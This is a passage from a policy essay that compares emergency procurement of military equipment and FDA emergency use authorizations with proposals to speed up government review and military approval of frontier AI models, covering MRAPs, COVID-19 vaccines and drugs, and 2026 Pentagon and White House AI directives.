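The urgent pathway survived. On December 9, 2025, the air force reissued the 2019 instruction word for word, with its own additions, as the Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025). It still cites a manual on JCIDS for the definition of a joint urgent need. In *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, the Department of War had told officials to remove such references from the acquisition rules, so the wording will presumably change. The instruction on the wider framework of pathways was also still in force in April 2026, when the Pentagon amended it, according to AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model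 v26.04.17* (2026).

If the reforms make ordinary purchases faster, fewer requests should qualify as urgent, because the urgent procedures are only for needs that the normal process would meet too late. Similarly, cutting a full review of an AI model from three months to three weeks would remove many of the cases for which people want an emergency track. However, when an entire organization is on a wartime footing, its officials may find it harder to tell a commander that a request can wait.

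### Competition, paperwork and testing

Urgent procurement saves time in several ways, and only some of them affect safety. For example, the Pentagon can skip competition between suppliers. It may then pay too much or miss a better product, but skipping competition does not make a given vehicle more dangerous.

Paperwork takes weeks even on the urgent track. Under the Department of Defense instruction, officials must receive certain documents 45 days before they meet to review a program. If the independent test director oversees the program, the director's office must have the test plans 60 days before testing begins. Those 60 days alone would use up the seven or eight weeks in the Defense Acquisition University's saying. To save time elsewhere, the instruction lets program managers write short documents in any suitable form, consult only the people directly affected, and do several steps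 at once. The risk is that fewer people get a chance to notice a mistake.

Unlike speeding up budgets and contracts, cutting safety tests removes evidence, which can be recovered only by running the tests after delivery. People who cite military procurement as proof that a review can shrink from years to weeks should say which steps were shortened. If most of the time was saved on budgets and contracts, we can learn little from the example about how many tests a reviewer could skip.

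A review of an AI release could be shortened by reducing queues and paperwork. For example, letting American and British testers work at the same time would save weeks without removing any tests. Unlike military procurement, the review has no competition between suppliers to cut, because the government isn't choosing a product.

### The mine-resistant vehicles of the Iraq war

The best-known American case is the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle, or MRAP. In early 2005, roadside bombs were killing American troops in Humvees, whose flat undersides take the full force of a blast from below. An MRAP stands higher and has a V-shaped hull that directs the blast outward. South Africa had used such vehicles since the 1970s, and American bomb-disposal teams already had a few.

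In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant, ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles. The Marine Corps bought more armored Humvees instead, because it expected to get them sooner. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2008 that the officials handling the request had not made a plan to meet it, looked for money, or put it before the council that could have decided whether to approve it. Commanders asked again in 2006 through the joint process, and nine companies received contracts in January 2007. That May, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the MRAP the Pentagon's highest-priority purchase.

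When Gates set up a task force on May 30, 2007, to push the program along, more than two years had passed since the first request, and none of that time had gone to testing. The present rules allow less time than that for an entire urgent purchase. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 5000.71* (2012), a general directive on urgent needs, replaced his memo. By then it was, if anything, less clear who should handle a request. In 2011 GAO counted at least 31 bodies in the Pentagon that dealt with urgent needs.

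The MRAP program moved very fast once it had priority. Gates wrote in his memoir, *Duty* (2014), that the Pentagon eventually bought some 27,000 vehicles for nearly $40 billion, or about $1.5 million each. Other estimates approach $50 billion. At $40 billion, the program cost about 13 times the ceiling on purchases under today's urgent pathway. The $200 million a year available under a finding of combat casualties would have bought roughly 130 vehicles. The MRAP shows what is possible when a defense secretary and Congress put one purchase ahead of everything else, but most urgent requests do not get that priority.

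GAO examined the program in *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) and in testimony the following year. It attributed the program's speed to simple requirements, proven technology and the use of several manufacturers. Competition increased because no single factory could build enough vehicles. Testing overlapped with production. The Army tested sample vehicles against gunfire and explosions, and the Pentagon ordered more of the designs that did well. Tests of reliability and everyday use continued while factories delivered vehicles to the war, so any fault they found was already present in vehicles that crews were driving.

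The MRAPs turned out to have some faults. They were tall and heavy, and many roads and canal banks in Iraq and Afghanistan could not support them. A military safety review counted 66 MRAP accidents between November 2007 and June 2008, nearly 40 of them involving rollovers. In June 2008, three American soldiers drowned in Afghanistan when their vehicle rolled into a canal. The military responded with more driver training and changes to the vehicles. In 2009 it ordered a smaller version with better suspension for Afghanistan's rough terrain. GAO warned that the services did not yet know what it would cost to maintain so many different models.

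The number of lives the MRAP saved is less certain. The program's office put it as high as 40,000. That is hard to believe, because about 7,000 American service members died in the two wars from all causes, and the estimate amounts to more than one life saved for every vehicle bought. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations*, the economists Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) used Pentagon records to study how deaths in army units changed as the units received better-protected vehicles. They found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with armored Humvees reduced deaths in infantry units, at a cost per life saved that they considered reasonable. Replacing armored Humvees with MRAPs did not appreciably reduce deaths further.

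Christopher Lamb and Sally Scudder defended the program in *Why the MRAP Is Worth the Money* (2012), after the two economists had criticized it in *Foreign Affairs*. Supporters could cite military figures that put the casualty rate in attacks on MRAPs at about 6%, compared with 22% for armored Humvees. The two sides were partly measuring different things, casualties per attack and a unit's total deaths. A vehicle can protect its crew much better in each explosion without reducing the unit's total deaths, for instance if commanders send it down roads they used to avoid, or if the enemy builds larger bombs. Commanders may also have given the first MRAPs to the units in most danger, which would make the vehicles look less effective than they were. Nobody assigned the vehicles at random, so these explanations are hard to separate.

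I think the evidence is strong that an MRAP protects the people inside when a bomb explodes under it, but the total number of lives saved remains very uncertain. Timing probably reduced that total, because most of the vehicles reached Iraq after violence there had begun to fall. The same vehicles would likely have done more good in 2005 and 2006.

Ending the program was also expensive. By 2013 the military was scrapping around 2,000 MRAPs in Afghanistan because it no longer needed them and shipping them home would have cost too much. It kept thousands for future use and gave others to allies and American police departments.

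### Britain's urgent operational requirements

Britain used a similar process in the same wars. When commanders found a gap in their equipment for a current or imminent operation, the Ministry of Defence could approve an urgent operational requirement (UOR). The Treasury paid for the equipment from a central reserve, and the ministry later had to decide whether to keep it at its own expense or dispose of it.

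This arrangement was faster than the American one because it didn't take money from other military programs, but it also gave the ministry less reason to fill known gaps in peacetime, since it could expect the Treasury to pay in wartime. From 2007 the ministry had to pay part of any UOR spending above an agreed level, which reduced the problem but didn't end it. An AI developer might likewise have less reason to finish the slow tests early if it could count on an expedited review whenever a crisis came.

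Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Support to High Intensity Operations* (2009) that urgent operational requirements (UORs) had given troops valuable equipment quickly. Most of the weaknesses were in support and training. Spare parts ran short, and soldiers had too few of the new vehicles to train on at home because nearly all of them went to the war. These shortages undermine one of the main safeguards of urgent fielding, users' ability to learn to work around known faults, since drivers who first see a vehicle when they arrive in Afghanistan have little time to learn.

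The Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 and was much more critical of how the process began. Before the invasion, the government did not want visible preparations to suggest it had already decided on war. Admiral Lord Boyce, then head of the armed forces, testified that the defence secretary had prevented him from talking to the military's chief of logistics. As a result, the ministry ordered some equipment too late. Some soldiers went into combat without the improved body armor the ministry had intended for them. An urgent track is of little use if the people who can open it have a political reason not to admit there is an emergency.

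After the invasion, British troops patrolled in Snatch Land Rovers, light vehicles that gave little protection against large roadside bombs. The ministry did not order about 100 Mastiffs, heavily armored vehicles closely related to one of the American MRAPs, until 2006. The inquiry concluded that the ministry had been slow to respond to the bombs and should not have tolerated the delay in providing better vehicles. It also found that no person or department was clearly responsible for identifying such gaps in equipment. Both countries had a fast way to buy vehicles but took years to use it properly. For AI, this suggests requiring a named official to answer each emergency request by a deadline, even if the answer is no.

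### Fixed equipment and buyers who use it

Urgent fielding is tolerable largely because the equipment stays the same. If one MRAP survives a test explosion, others built to the same design should survive a similar one, and the result will still hold next month. Because the vehicles are similar, engineers can also use field reports of forty rollovers to learn about the next one, and mechanics can then fit a new suspension to every vehicle. When a service wants to improve equipment beyond the approved request, the Department of Defense may require a new or amended request, which is a natural point to reconsider the evidence.

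A developer can change an AI service every week, so a disposition decision made after a year might concern a model that no longer exists. Decisions about fixed equipment can also become outdated when conditions change. The military had to buy a different version of the MRAP for Afghanistan because the roads and bombs there were different from those in Iraq.

The military is also both the buyer and the user, so it gains from early delivery and suffers many of the losses. The official who accepts a risk can consult the troops who will face it, order them to train, restrict where they drive, and require reports of every accident. This does not mean that individual soldiers consent, since they have to drive what they are given.

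An AI developer that releases a model to the public has much less control. It can filter requests and close accounts, but it can't order users to take a course or report what went wrong. Many of the people at risk may not be users, such as the owners of a computer system that somebody attacks with the model's help. A restricted release to the hospital vendor's engineers would be closer to the military case, because the vendor could supervise them and report faults to the developer. The patients whose records are at stake would still have no part in the decision.

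Other features of urgent procurement depend less on either condition. Whatever the product, a senior official can make a written finding, someone else can check the request, and the applicant can show that the ordinary process would take too long. Testers can keep looking for faults even when there is no time to fix them all. It also matters who gets the product afterward. The military had judged the risks of MRAPs for trained crews facing bombs in a war, and when American police departments received the vehicles, those judgments did not establish whether an MRAP was safe or useful on a county road.

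## Emergency authorization of medicines and tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not make, buy or use the products it reviews, so its emergency procedure is a closer match for a government review of AI models than the Pentagon's is. Ordinarily, a company has to convince the FDA that a medicine works and is acceptably safe before selling it. The FDA accepts weaker evidence for an emergency use authorization (EUA). It issued EUAs for vaccines, drugs and tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of those decisions held up much better than others.

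### The declaration and the legal test

Congress created the power to issue emergency authorizations in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA’s Related Authorities*. An authorization usually requires two earlier findings. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the secretary of homeland security, defense or health first determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify emergency authorizations. For COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, the determination came on February 4, 2020, and the declaration on March 27.

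Officials can make the finding that allows emergency authorization before an emergency has started. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* page lists an August 2025 finding, based on the potential for an emergency, about New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Acting on a potential emergency gives officials time to prepare, but it also makes it easier to apply the emergency standard too broadly.

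The declaration does not authorize any particular product. For each one, the FDA, acting for the health secretary, has to conclude that:

- the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease
- it is reasonable to believe, given all the available evidence, that the product may be effective against that disease
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative

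The EUA standard is looser than the standard for full approval mainly because it requires only that a product "may be effective". Full approval of a drug requires substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. For an EUA, the FDA has to consider such studies only if they exist. In guidance cited by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021), the FDA acknowledges that this is a lower level of evidence. The FDA still has to weigh benefits against risks, but with less evidence its estimates of both are less certain.

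The last condition could be hard for an AI developer to meet. In the hospital case, the developer would have to show that the models already on sale are not good enough for the vendor's engineers, even though some of them can search source code for flaws.

### Conditions and duration

An EUA comes with conditions. As far as practicable, the FDA must make sure that health workers and patients know that the product has only an emergency authorization, what its significant benefits and risks are, and how much about them is unknown. Patients must also learn that they can refuse it. Harmful effects must be monitored and reported, and the manufacturer must keep records that the FDA can inspect. The FDA may restrict who distributes the product, who administers it and which patients get it, and it may waive some manufacturing rules.

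An EUA lasts until the health secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorization. After a year, the secretary must explain to the company in writing what is preventing full approval, but remaining unapproved has no automatic consequence. After an authorization ends, patients who have already received the product can continue using it if their doctors find this necessary.

The U.S. Code also requires the FDA to publish every authorization and revocation with its reasons, which is more than the US government does for its AI reviews. However, the law leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, which makes them difficult to challenge in court. It sets a low minimum for evidence and lets the FDA decide how much more to require, and the amount the FDA required varied widely in 2020.

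### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

On April 29, 2020, Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech got clearance to start testing their vaccine on people in the United States, according to a regulatory filing by Pfizer (2022). That October, before anyone outside the trial knew its results, the FDA described the evidence it would want in *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020). At least one large, well-designed trial had to show safety and efficacy in a "clear and compelling manner". The best estimate of efficacy had to be at least 50%, and the lower end of the margin of error had to be above 30%. This was far stricter than "may be effective", because the vaccine might go to millions of healthy people.

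The most disputed demand was for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the participants had to be observed for that long. Krause and Gruber (2020), two FDA vaccine officials, explained in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that harmful effects plausibly linked to a vaccine generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves some time to notice and study them. Two months of follow-up also shows whether protection outlasts the body's first, short-lived immune response. For a full license, the FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up. Some of the FDA's outside advisers worried that two months was too short, according to FDA slides (2020), and the World Health Organization had proposed three.

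The two-month rule was also politically awkward because it probably ruled out a vaccine before the November presidential election, as CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* pointed out. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) noted reports that the White House had blocked stricter guidance before the FDA published its own. Because the FDA published its requirements before the results came in, anyone who wanted a lower standard afterward would have had to argue for it openly.

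Pfizer applied on November 20. The trial had randomly assigned about 44,000 participants to the vaccine or a placebo. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) reports that among the 36,621 participants in the main analysis, there were 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%, of the cases. Safety data on about 38,000 people, with the required two months of median follow-up, raised no concern serious enough to prevent authorization.

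On December 10, 2020, the FDA's advisory committee voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outweighed its risks. The FDA authorized the vaccine the next day, three weeks after the application (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*).

Those three weeks came after nearly seven months of testing in people, which matters if they are cited in support of a faster AI review. The FDA had also asked for manufacturing data at least a month before any application, and for notice within 24 hours of an interim result that might lead to one. Fink (2020) told the committee in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines* that FDA staff spent the three weeks checking Pfizer's analyses against the underlying data and running their own. The agency saved time mainly by preparing early and accepting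 a shorter follow-up, while keeping the large randomized trial and the outside committee.

The rest of the evidence came later. In May 2021 the FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine Frequently Asked Questions* still said that there were few data on whether the vaccine stopped people from infecting others, and none on how long protection would last. The safety analysis, which included about 19,000 vaccinated people, was also too small to rule out rare side effects. If none of those people had a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,300, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of people observed. Two people in Britain had severe allergic reactions soon after vaccinations began there, a problem the trials had not shown. In June 2021, after many millions of doses, the FDA added a warning about heart inflammation, a rare side effect that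 mostly affected young men.

The FDA granted full approval for people aged 16 and over on August 23, 2021, 255 days after the EUA. By then, about 12,000 vaccinated participants had at least six months of follow-up, and estimated efficacy was 91%.

The early authorization also damaged the trial meant to supply the later evidence. Krause and Gruber had written that an EUA should not by itself lead researchers to vaccinate the placebo group, because the comparison would then be lost. But from December 14, three days after the authorization, as participants became eligible for vaccination, the researchers told them which injection they had received and offered the vaccine to those who had received the placebo, according to an FDA statistical review published by the House Oversight Committee (2024). Any other course would have been hard to justify, since the participants had volunteered during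 a pandemic and other people could now get the vaccine.

Early release of an AI model would interfere less with the remaining tests, because testers can run the same weights in a laboratory afterward. But a study of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task needs a comparison group that doesn't use it, which is harder to maintain once the model is widely used.

### Hydroxychloroquine

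On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, for COVID-19, following a request that day from another federal office, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). The evidence was thin. Both drugs acted against the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement compared with an unspecified control group. A French study of 20 patients, who were not randomly assigned to treatment, found less virus in those who took hydroxychloroquine.

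The FDA had sensible reasons to accept some uncertainty. Doctors had used both drugs for decades and knew their main side effects. The FDA limited the EUA to hospitalized patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not join a clinical trial. Many doctors were already prescribing the drugs, which made it harder to supply patients who took them for other diseases.

The mistake was partly in the pharmacology. Laboratory studies measured the concentration of the drug needed in the fluid around infected cells to stop the virus. The studies behind the authorization compared this with the drug's much higher concentration in lung tissue, where much of it is inside cells. According to the FDA's revocation memo of June 15 (2020), the agency's pharmacologists later decided that the right comparison was with the free drug in a patient's blood plasma. By that measure, the authorized doses were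 far too low to stop the virus, and high enough doses would have been toxic. The pharmacologists submitted this analysis on May 15, seven weeks after the authorization. A slightly longer review might have caught the problem without waiting for a trial.

A randomized trial of 150 hospitalized patients then found that hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any faster. Britain's much larger RECOVERY trial found no benefit either. About 26% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with about 24% of those who received usual care. As reports of heart problems continued, the FDA revoked the EUA 79 days after issuing it.

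Politics probably made the initial authorization harder to refuse. President Trump had promoted the drugs repeatedly, and critics accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science, according to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020). Rick Bright, who had led BARDA, objected that some of the doses came from plants in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected (Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020)). The FDA said it had tested samples and that they met its standards. The request came from another part of the government rather than from a private company that had to defend an application, and the FDA granted it within a day.

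The decisive evidence for the revocation came from randomized trials that researchers ran separately from the EUA, so the end of a bad authorization after only 11 weeks is weak evidence that the emergency system worked. Doctors treating patients under the EUA could not tell whether a patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug. If an AI review drops a test before release, somebody would likewise need to run it afterward, because the developer's usage records may not be enough to answer the same question.

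After the revocation, doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 because it kept its full approval for malaria, lupus and arthritis.

### The antibody tests of spring 2020

Antibody tests check the blood for signs of a past infection. On March 16, 2020, the FDA said that companies could sell such tests for COVID-19 without an EUA. A company had to check its own test, notify the agency and add warnings to the label. By the end of April, well over 100 tests were on the market. Many were inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed FDA approval.

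On May 4 the FDA reversed the policy. It required commercial manufacturers to apply for an EUA within ten business days and published minimum accuracy levels. In general, a test had to detect at least 90% of past infections and give a negative result for at least 95% of people who had never had the virus.

The second figure matters more than it seems, because few people had yet had COVID-19. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had it. A test that just meets the FDA's minimum finds 45 of them but also gives false positives to about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of its positive results are wrong. If the test wrongly flags 15% of uninfected people, it gives about 143 false positives and the same 45 correct ones. Someone with a false positive might think they were immune and stop taking precautions.

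The FDA had been trying not to repeat a mistake from a few weeks earlier, when its rules were too strict. The February 2020 emergency declaration for tests meant that hospital and university laboratories needed an EUA for tests that they could ordinarily have developed and used on their own. The official test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention turned out to be faulty, and the country lost weeks in which it could have tracked the virus. The FDA relaxed the rule at the end of the month. In March it relaxed the rules much further for antibody tests, partly because it did not expect anyone to use them as the only basis for a diagnosis. Two of the officials responsible, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the March policy had been flawed.

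Of the four cases, this failure is the closest to a voluntary AI review in which developers test their own models. The FDA had essentially left review of the antibody tests to the sellers rather than shortening it, and buyers had no good way to tell which sellers had done it properly. The problem was also fairly easy to fix, because government scientists could check a test against stored blood samples already known to contain or lack antibodies, which takes days rather than months. Skipping a quick independent check is hard to justify when one is available, even in an emergency.

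### When the virus changed

Monoclonal antibodies are laboratory-made proteins that attach to one part of a virus and keep it from entering cells. The FDA authorized the first one for COVID-19, Eli Lilly's bamlanivimab, on November 9, 2020. By the following spring, variants it could not block had spread, and on April 16, 2021, the FDA revoked the authorization for using bamlanivimab alone.

The same thing then happened to its successors. In January 2022, when Omicron caused more than 99% of American cases, the FDA limited two antibody combinations, one from Lilly and one from Regeneron, to patients infected with a susceptible variant, which excluded almost everyone. It withdrew sotrovimab, which still worked against early Omicron, first from the regions where a newer subvariant was most common and then, on April 5, from the whole country. By the end of November 2022, none of the antibodies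 authorized as treatments was still in use.

The FDA had authorized the drugs because they probably worked against the virus then in circulation. The drugs had not changed, but they were no longer likely to work against the virus that was circulating by then. The agency had allowed for this possibility in December 2020, when Fink's slides listed changes in how the disease spreads or causes illness among the reasons to revise or revoke a vaccine's EUA.

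The FDA could act quickly because laboratories tested each antibody against new variants and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated how common each variant was in each region. Neither kind of information depended on the manufacturer's patients. Without it, doctors would have had to notice that treated patients were doing worse, which is slow and difficult when most patients recover anyway.

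### How far an AI model resembles a drug

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that AI models should go through a process that proves them safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). A month later David Sacks, another White House adviser, defended the new executive order by stressing that it did not create such a process (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). In October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said that drug companies spend about a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and that AI needs at least a comparable requirement (凤凰网, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

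Hinton's main point is about the burden of proof, and that part of the analogy applies easily to AI. A law can require a developer to show that a model is safe, instead of requiring the government to show that it is dangerous. It is harder to decide what the developer would have to show.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a company must run a minimum set of experiments, and the government then decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results. They doubted that simply copying the FDA's system would work for frontier AI because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody knows the range of possible harms well enough to put probabilities on them, the risks can spread from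 one person to another, and several companies may share the work of building and deploying a system. They thought that better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval more workable.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a report from the same year that draws on their paper, was more favorable. It argued that approval regulation deserves serious consideration, but that governments should carry out several preparatory recommendations before applying it to frontier models. It also noted that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. For some devices, the FDA approves later software changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. But most of the approved AI devices do one job, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan. They show that an agency can review AI with a defined task, while the main difficulty is reviewing AI without one.

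Pfizer's trial could produce a clear answer because its question was narrow. It compared cases of one disease, from seven days after the second dose, in people who had not already had the virus. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent measure, because users may ask it to repair hospital software, plan a wedding or write malware, and good results on the first task are weak evidence about the others.

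AI models also differ from medicines in who bears the risk. Someone offered an authorized vaccine gets a fact sheet and can refuse the vaccine, and a person who takes it receives both the benefit and most of the risk. An attack carried out with an AI model harms people who were never told about the risk or asked to accept it. Medicines can harm outsiders too, as when doctors overuse antibiotics and resistant bacteria spread, but the FDA's comparison of benefits and risks mostly concerns the patient.

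Another difference is that attackers search for weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards. If a drug reaction affects 1 in 1,000 people in a well-run trial, it will probably affect about 1 in 1,000 similar patients later. But if a filter stops 999 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, its failure rate after release may be far higher, because an attacker who finds the request that works can send it again or tell others about it. Testing a larger sample of ordinary users does not solve this, so testers attack the filter deliberately.

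The FDA could also draw on decades of records on other vaccines when it shortened the vaccine's follow-up. Krause and Gruber concluded from those records that most related harm would appear within six weeks. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, so a regulator who chose a two-month observation period for AI would have little evidence to support it.

Drug companies also test their own products, but they do so under FDA rules, and the agency can inspect the trial sites and reanalyze the data. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that nothing equivalent exists for AI, because the companies under review have most of the people and computing power needed for a serious check. This is more a weakness of present institutions than of the analogy, and funding and legal access could reduce it.

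An EUA fits AI better than full approval does in one respect, because it must name the disease that the product may treat. An emergency permission for AI could likewise name a task, such as repairing the hospital vendor's records software. Reviewers could then test the model on similar code with known flaws, and count how many it finds and how often its patches break something. The developer could also enforce the limit better than the FDA can enforce a label, but only while it keeps the weights on its own machines. Doctors went on prescribing hydroxychloroquine after the FDA revoked its EUA, whereas a developer can prevent most other uses of a model by offering only a scanner for one codebase.

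Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body under government oversight, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Under this plan, as described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States. Aviation is a useful comparison because crashes can kill people on the ground, but the physical forces on an aircraft don't adapt to its design the way attackers adapt to a new AI filter.

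These proposals differ mostly in who would have the power to stop a release. A developer also needs to know what it must do to pass. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, said after the restrictions of June 2026 that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model released. In October 2020, six weeks before the first vaccine application arrived, the FDA published about a dozen pages of guidance on what vaccine makers had to do to get emergency authorization.

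## Faster approval of AI for military use

Developers have usually released a commercial AI model by the time the armed forces consider it. Military approval therefore covers whether a particular unit may use the model on a particular network for a particular job, not whether the model is released. This is the one area in which the US government has openly tried to speed up the approval of frontier AI. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) that aims to put the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release. The memo also sets up a board that can waive many of the rules that hinder this.

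### The checks that the memo calls blockers

Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes authorizations to operate, testing and evaluation, and certification. These checks serve different purposes. Suppose an Army hospital wants to use a newly released model to search its patient-records software for flaws.

Before anyone connects the model to the hospital's network, a senior official has to grant an authorization to operate. Staff describe how the system works, and an assessor checks its security controls, such as who can log in and where the data go. The official then decides whether the remaining cybersecurity risk is acceptable. The authorization concerns the security of the system and the network around it, and is only weak evidence that the model will find any flaws. Other parts of the Pentagon don't automatically accept it, so a vendor may go through much the same process several times.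 Hegseth wants more "reciprocity", under which one office relies on another's decision.

Testing and evaluation checks whether the system does its job. Developmental testers compare it with its specifications, and operational testers have ordinary users try it. At the hospital, operational testers might watch what the staff do when the model proposes a bad patch.

A product is certified when a specialist body finds that it meets a particular standard. A device that jams drones, for example, needs certification for the radio frequencies it uses. The hospital's model would need few certificates, while a targeting system built into an aircraft could need several.

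The effect of waiving a check depends on whether another office has already done it. The Army loses little evidence if it relies on a security assessment that the Navy has completed. But if nobody has tried the model with hospital staff, an office that waives that trial cannot get the results elsewhere.

### Thirty days and a monthly board

The memo directs the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's work on AI, to agree with vendors on a schedule that allows models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this timeline will be a primary criterion in future purchases of models. The criterion applies to vendors and delivery schedules, and it sets no deadline for testers to approve a model. Testers will probably still feel pressure to move quickly, because the CDAO has to report every month on how fast its priority projects deploy,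 and a project that holds a model back for more tests will look slow. The memo also calls for measures of usage and of effects on the mission, but not for a regular count of errors or accidents.

The testing doesn't all have to fit into those 30 days. If officials also tested a model on military tasks during the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, they could have two months or more to evaluate it before troops used it. But that review covers only models with strong cyber capabilities.

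The Barrier Removal Board meets monthly under the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. It can waive requirements that do not come from statute and refer other obstacles upward for immediate resolution. Those cases go to the deputy secretary, according to Lopez's official report of a speech by Hegseth, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memo gives the board no standard for granting a waiver beyond a general instruction to approach risk tradeoffs as if the country were at war. Waivers have no maximum duration, and the board does not have to publish them or tell Congress.

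A companion memo created another new body meant to clear obstacles, the CTO Action Group, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The law firm expects the group and the board to shorten contracting, testing and authorization.

Since August 2025, the CDAO has reported to the under secretary who runs the board, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on October 14, 2026. The CDAO includes the division that promotes responsible use of AI, so if that division's staff object to a waiver, they have to object to their own superior.

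### What the board cannot waive

The board has no power over statutory requirements, and the memo does not list them. One requires a major program to finish operational testing before full production. Congress wrote it with ships and aircraft in mind. It may do little to slow a chatbot subscription, because a subscription has no production line.

Another statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, requires agencies to protect their information systems, so the board could not excuse the Army hospital from securing its network. But the detailed procedure for an authorization to operate comes largely from executive policy, some of which binds the whole government, not just the Pentagon. It is unclear how much of that policy the board could waive. Hegseth could set aside a statute only under another statute that allows it, such as the rapid acquisition law, which requires written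 findings and sets spending limits.

The law of war is also outside the board's power, and so, presumably, are orders from the president, even though these are not statutes.

At least some checks remain. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on September 8, eight months after the memo. Pentagon teams writing proprietary software may use only AI tools that have formal cybersecurity approval. They must treat code from a model as unverified, have a person approve any change to functions that affect safety or security, and record which models and versions they used. These records would be valuable in any fast track, because teams could use them to trace the affected software when a model is later found to be faulty.

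### The presidential directive of June 2026

On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security. It calls for frontier models to reach national security staff "without delay" and for the removal of unnecessary barriers, but it also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. If the Barrier Removal Board tried to waive all testing of a system, it would now seem to contradict the president's directive.

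The directive also requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval. Each such update would give officials a chance to ask for new tests. But if the Pentagon also wants every new model within a month, they will have to make these decisions often and quickly.

Agencies must review their AI guidance every year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI. They had the same deadline for speeding up purchases of new models, so the faster purchasing did not have to wait for the test methods.

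The directive's only rule on exceptions concerns supplier contracts. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. An agency head can make an exception for up to one year when national security requires it, with measures to reduce the risk and closer oversight. The agency head must personally report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The January memo requires neither an end date nor a written report to the White House when the board waives a test, though the Pentagon could easily apply the directive's conditions to those waivers.

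### Autonomous weapons

Since 2012, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required a special review of weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. According to the department's announcement of the latest revision, in January 2023, senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. The first review involves the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The exemptions include some systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles while a person supervises.

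The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review, but not the legal review of the weapon, when there is an urgent military need. This power is much narrower than the board's because it covers one specified review and requires one senior official to decide that the need is urgent.

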